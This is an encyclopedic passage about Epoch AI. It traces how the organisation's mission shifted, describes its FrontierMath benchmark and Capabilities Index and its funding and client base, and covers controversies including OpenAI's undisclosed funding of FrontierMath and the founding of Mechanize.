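In 2022 the founders wanted to clarify "when and how" transformative AI would arrive. In 2023 Epoch AI described itself as "investigating the trajectory of Artificial Intelligence", without mentioning transformative AI. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Sevilla gave the mission as "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI". By 2026 Epoch AI had replaced "the trajectory of AI" with "the drivers, progress, and impact of artificial intelligence".

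The founders wanted to know when transformative AI would arrive, a question that has an answer even if nobody could check theirs for decades. The 2025 mission concerns AI's trajectory, which has no such end point. Its wording also changed the goal from finding something out to making sure other people know it. In 2022 the intended readers were grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers. Under the newer mission, a chart that helps a journalist is a success even if it does nothing to narrow estimates of when transformative AI will arrive.

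Sevilla's own priorities changed less than the wording of the mission. In 2024 he told Filan that a key question for Epoch AI was when AI would reach different levels of automation and how fast the transition would be, which is close to the 2022 mission. The organisation's current account of its origins leaves out some of this history. Epoch AI now writes that it was founded to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective", but its founders had announced an organisation to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI.

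Sevilla supports the broader mission mainly because he thinks people who know more about AI will, on average, make better decisions about it, though he expects to disagree with some of them. He wrote that otherwise most of the information would stay with a few people who work closely on the technology, while policymakers, journalists and other industries would get a limited and delayed view. He also said the field moves so quickly that Epoch AI has to change its focus often.

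The main funder's description of Epoch's work also broadened. Open Philanthropy had described the 2022 grant as support for forecasting transformative AI. Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Its record *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives the purpose as research on "the trajectory and impact of AI", including its economic effects.

### Testing what models can do

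Training compute measures what developers put into a model, but forecasters also need to know how capable the resulting model is. Sevilla told Filan that nobody could predict well what a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP would be able to do, and that Epoch AI had started its own benchmarking programme partly for that reason.

The best-known result is FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can use up to a million tokens and run its own Python code before it submits a short program that returns the answer. The answer is often a whole number or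 a formula, so a computer can mark it. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit.

At the launch, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, and by January 2026 models had collectively solved 17 of its 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the original tiers and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026.

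Those last scores are for a corrected version of the test. An audit had found errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, and Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. The ranking of models stayed much the same, but all the scores rose. The old version had therefore understated how good the models were, and a forecaster who used it to judge how far AI was from research mathematics would have been too pessimistic.

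With scores so close to the maximum, Epoch AI turned to problems that no mathematician had solved. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open that August. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. These problems have no answer key that could leak, but an error in translating a problem into Lean could make it easier than intended.

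Any single benchmark loses its usefulness in this way, and scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable. The Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced in October 2025, combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one. If model B scores 60% on the new test, B is probably more capable, even on the old test, which it never took. The method uses many such overlaps to put all the models on one scale. Epoch AI (2026) requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. Google DeepMind commissioned the paper behind the method and co-wrote it with Epoch AI's researchers.

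In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, but was only a single data point. Epoch AI had just moved to a Bayesian method, which gives the probability that one model is better than another. Under this method, the chance that Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 72%, so models with close scores can easily be ranked in the wrong order.

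Forecasters can use the index to measure progress without knowing a model's training compute, which developers now rarely publish. But nobody knows what score would correspond to transformative AI, just as nobody knows how much compute it would take.

### The economy and the chip supply

GATE, the successor to Davidson's takeoff model, came out in March 2025 and is the project closest to the original mission. In this model of the economy, investors pay for AI hardware and research, which lets AI automate more work. Automation raises output, which funds further investment.

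Epoch AI reported that the model can produce explosive growth, with more than a fifth of each year's output going back into AI, even when it is uncertain how much work AI will ever be able to do. The result shows how strong the feedback could be if the assumptions hold, but it isn't much of a forecast, because Epoch AI still had to calibrate the model with real-world data. Before the release, Sevilla had told Filan that he hoped for pictures of the future that were "if not realistic, at least illustrative". He was also disappointed that mainstream economists had done so little work on the subject.

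Epoch AI gathers much more direct evidence about hardware. Its staff use satellite images and permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and construction schedule of large data centres. Developers have to build the capacity before they can use it, so these records indicate in advance how much compute will be available. They also depend less on what developers choose to disclose than the list of models does.

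Based on chip shipments, the total AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the largest training run's share of the new capacity would double each year. Developers can sustain that for a while by moving chips from other work or training for longer, but not indefinitely. Identifying this limit required data on chips as well as the list of models.

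Epoch AI also estimates from the shipment data that about 72% of the compute shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Where the chips go matters a great deal to governments but has little direct bearing on when transformative AI will arrive, so it would have fit poorly in the 2022 agenda.

### Short reports and polls

In 2025 Epoch AI published 38 Data Insights, short analyses that each present one chart and one main finding. It also published 40 issues of a newsletter in which researchers give their own opinions, ten times as many as in 2024. It published 14 longer reports and papers, 30% fewer than in 2024. The website had 987,000 active users, more than four times as many as the year before. An organisation that wants society to understand AI has good reason to publish more short pieces and fewer long ones, though a short analysis has less room to explain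 the assumptions behind a number.

One of these analyses compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the gap as consistent with smuggling but not proof of it. In a longer report, David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year, much faster than chips have improved.

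Other projects measure how people use AI. Epoch AI runs polls, which show that near-daily use has more than doubled. It has also built a data explorer from the metadata of 8.3 million ChatGPT messages. The two sources complement each other because people may misremember how often they use a chatbot, and ChatGPT records don't show their use of other AI products.

The staff kept working on the older question. In July 2026 they published a report on how far AI research can be split into tasks that run in parallel. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called that question critical to whether AI progress could accelerate out of control. That autumn they released InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can automate AI research. Their answer in October was "not yet". This work is now a small part of what Epoch AI does.

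### Independence and money

Epoch AI left its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, in early 2025 and became an independent charity with its own board. The members are Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had both written forecasting models for Open Philanthropy. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI had 21 full-time staff and had spent $5 million that year, 70% more than in 2024. Sevilla, director since 2022, now has the title of chief executive, according to Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*.

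Epoch AI also took on 13 paid research projects and consultations in 2025. The clients listed in its *Funders* include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic; the British government and the EU's AI Office; and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Sevilla wrote that this work subsidises the public data, and that clients with real problems help Epoch AI decide what to study. Epoch AI charges at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise the clients.

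Some of the companies whose models Epoch AI tests are therefore also its customers. Google DeepMind paid for *AI in 2030*, a report that found that the likely obstacles to continued growth in AI could be overcome. This conclusion suits a company investing heavily in that growth, but it probably didn't result from the funding, because Sevilla had already told Filan that he expected compute to keep growing very fast until about the end of the decade.

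The rules for accepting clients have become a little stricter. In June 2025 Sevilla listed five questions that Epoch AI asks about a possible project, such as whether it can publish the results and whether the client makes important decisions about AI. Epoch AI now also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

Client work hasn't replaced the main funder. The table shows the grants that Epoch AI lists from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

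| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 (February 2025 according to Good Ventures) | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data-centre tracker |
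| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Coefficient Giving's grants total $47.8 million. Nearly half of that came from one grant in October 2026, which is about four and a half times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. The other donations with published amounts add up to $2.2 million, from donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Coefficient Giving has provided about 96% of the listed donations. In 2023 Epoch AI wanted one or two more funders to make it more independent. It has found more than that, but none large enough to replace Coefficient Giving.

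Good Ventures dates the $4.13 million grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch AI does, and describes it as covering two years. Epoch AI's accounts fit the earlier date better. It raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025, and the other donations it lists for that year total nearly $10 million. Adding this grant would bring them to about $14 million. It would also be strange for a foundation to award two years of general support in February and twice as much again in April. Open Philanthropy may have agreed to the grant in 2024 and completed the paperwork later, but neither organisation explains the difference.

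### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI's relationship with OpenAI caused more trouble than its dependence on one foundation. When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't say that OpenAI had paid for the work. It first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3 and the model's FrontierMath score.

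In January 2025, a contractor on the project complained in a LessWrong post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had asked contributors to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email. The contractor thought most contributors had assumed that only Epoch AI would have the questions and answers. Some might not have taken part if they had known their work could help an AI company improve its models.

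Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director, apologised in a reply. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming the funder or disclosing that OpenAI could see much of the data, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Fortune (2025) reported the apology, and two days later Epoch AI published the main terms.

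Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but a "holdout" set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

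Epoch AI's statements differ on how much the contract prevented. Besiroglu's reply suggests that staff couldn't tell contributors about the funder, while the later clarification says they had been free to disclose that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if the contract only prohibited naming OpenAI, and Besiroglu wrote that some mathematicians knew about funding from an unnamed laboratory. Sevilla later said that Epoch AI had told only the contributors who asked. Epoch AI was therefore responsible for much of the secrecy towards contributors. The clarification doesn't say whether staff could have told them about the sponsor's access to the answers.

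The holdout set was a weaker safeguard than it first seemed. Besiroglu said OpenAI hadn't seen it, so it allowed independent checks. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that the set was still in development, and according to the clarification, OpenAI would receive its questions but not the solutions. So nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed o3's score when the company announced it. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate.

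A company that has the questions and answers can promise not to train on them and still use them to test hundreds of experimental models, keeping whichever design does best. Commenters on LessWrong argued that this would help OpenAI much more than an occasional score from Epoch AI. OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The short time between the delivery of the problems and the announcement of o3 makes that plausible, but it isn't evidence about later models.

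Sevilla conceded in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in its models' results. He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, give companies equal access and name the funders before release. The promise didn't cover Tier 4, which OpenAI had already commissioned, though Epoch AI held back the solutions to 20 of its problems. OpenAI remained a client, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data, probably the one that found errors in 42% of the problems. A rival's model ranked first on the corrected test, which is some reassurance that OpenAI's funding didn't skew the results in its favour.

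Open Philanthropy also made a $70,000 grant in March 2025, which Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* describes as support for a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the benchmark's problems. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell how a model that scores 25% compares with people.

### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a company that makes the data and simulated workplaces needed to train AI to do people's jobs. Its stated aim was the "full automation of all work". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported the hostile reception.

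The founders included Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. With Besiroglu, they had written much of Epoch AI's work on forecasting, including the study of algorithmic progress and the Direct Approach. All three had also co-written GATE, a paper with nine authors that had come out a month earlier. Epoch AI lost several of the people most closely associated with its original question, though its mission had begun to change well before they left.

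Critics in the effective altruism movement felt betrayed. Epoch AI's largest grants came from a programme to reduce the risks of AI, and the critics thought the founders were now using what they had learned to bring those risks closer. Others replied that Epoch AI had never claimed to be a safety organisation and that some of the founders had been open about their views. The accusation that Mechanize was using research paid for by safety donors is hard to judge, since nobody specified which results it was using, and most of Epoch AI's results were public anyway. But donors had also paid the founders' salaries while they gained experience that wasn't available to everyone.

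Some commenters thought that Sevilla was leaving too. In *All of Jaime Sevilla's Comments + Replies*, he denied it and said he would continue to run Epoch AI for the public benefit. In his June statement, he added that Epoch AI wasn't a company incubator, but that staff with strong and differing beliefs would naturally go their own ways. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Epoch AI might negotiate a fairly priced deal with former staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

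A reader of that statement saw a problem for its central argument, because Epoch AI's staff know more about AI than almost anyone, and several of them had just made what the reader considered a terrible decision. One case can't refute a claim about averages, but it does show that people who agree on the data can draw opposite conclusions from it when they want different things from AI.

### Whether the research speeds AI up

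The worry that Epoch's publications might encourage companies to scale up their models dates from its announcement in 2022. Sevilla thought then that companies already had strong incentives to invest. In 2024 he conceded to Filan that a better understanding of AI helps people build it, "to an extent". He believed companies already knew most of what Epoch AI published, and that the benefit of a better-informed public had to be weighed against any acceleration. He was undecided whether slower progress would be better.

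Later in the same interview, he said that Epoch AI could see the forest while companies concentrated on the trees. If that gives it insights the companies lack, its work is more useful to them than he first implied. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote in a testimonial for Epoch AI that the company applied the method behind the Capabilities Index to its unreleased models, to support "a wide variety of decision-making". Google DeepMind was also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, so the same research may help with both progress and safety.

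By 2025 Sevilla personally supported faster AI development, partly because he wanted people close to him to benefit from it. He rejected the suggestion that he therefore worked at Epoch AI for selfish reasons. He had turned down opportunities at large AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

As an organisation, Epoch AI is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for society. It acknowledges that FrontierMath and its research on scaling may advance the technology, and it will take on work that speeds AI up or slows it down as long as the primary purpose is public understanding. In 2022, its test was whether a publication would do more harm than good. The 2025 statement doesn't mention that test, though staff may still apply it. Without the test, Epoch AI could publish work meant primarily to inform the public even if it expected the work to do more harm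 than good.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The researchers ran the tests offline and presented them as a warning about how fast such abilities are spreading. The warning is useful to people who write and update software, but attackers can also learn from it that the approach works and roughly what it costs.

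Epoch AI's neutrality has helped it with policymakers. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said in a testimonial that people in Washington trusted Epoch AI whatever their position on AI. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies, though it will estimate how many developers a proposed rule would affect. Its staff may give their own opinions in public.

Its investments are harder to reconcile with this policy. Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it would have more money during an AI boom, when it expects to be busiest and its work would matter most. This is a reasonable hedge, but Epoch AI also publishes figures on chip sales and data centres that investors use, and it stands to gain if those figures encourage them to buy. It discloses its investment policy but not the size of its holdings, so outsiders can't tell whether the conflict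 of interest is trivial or serious.
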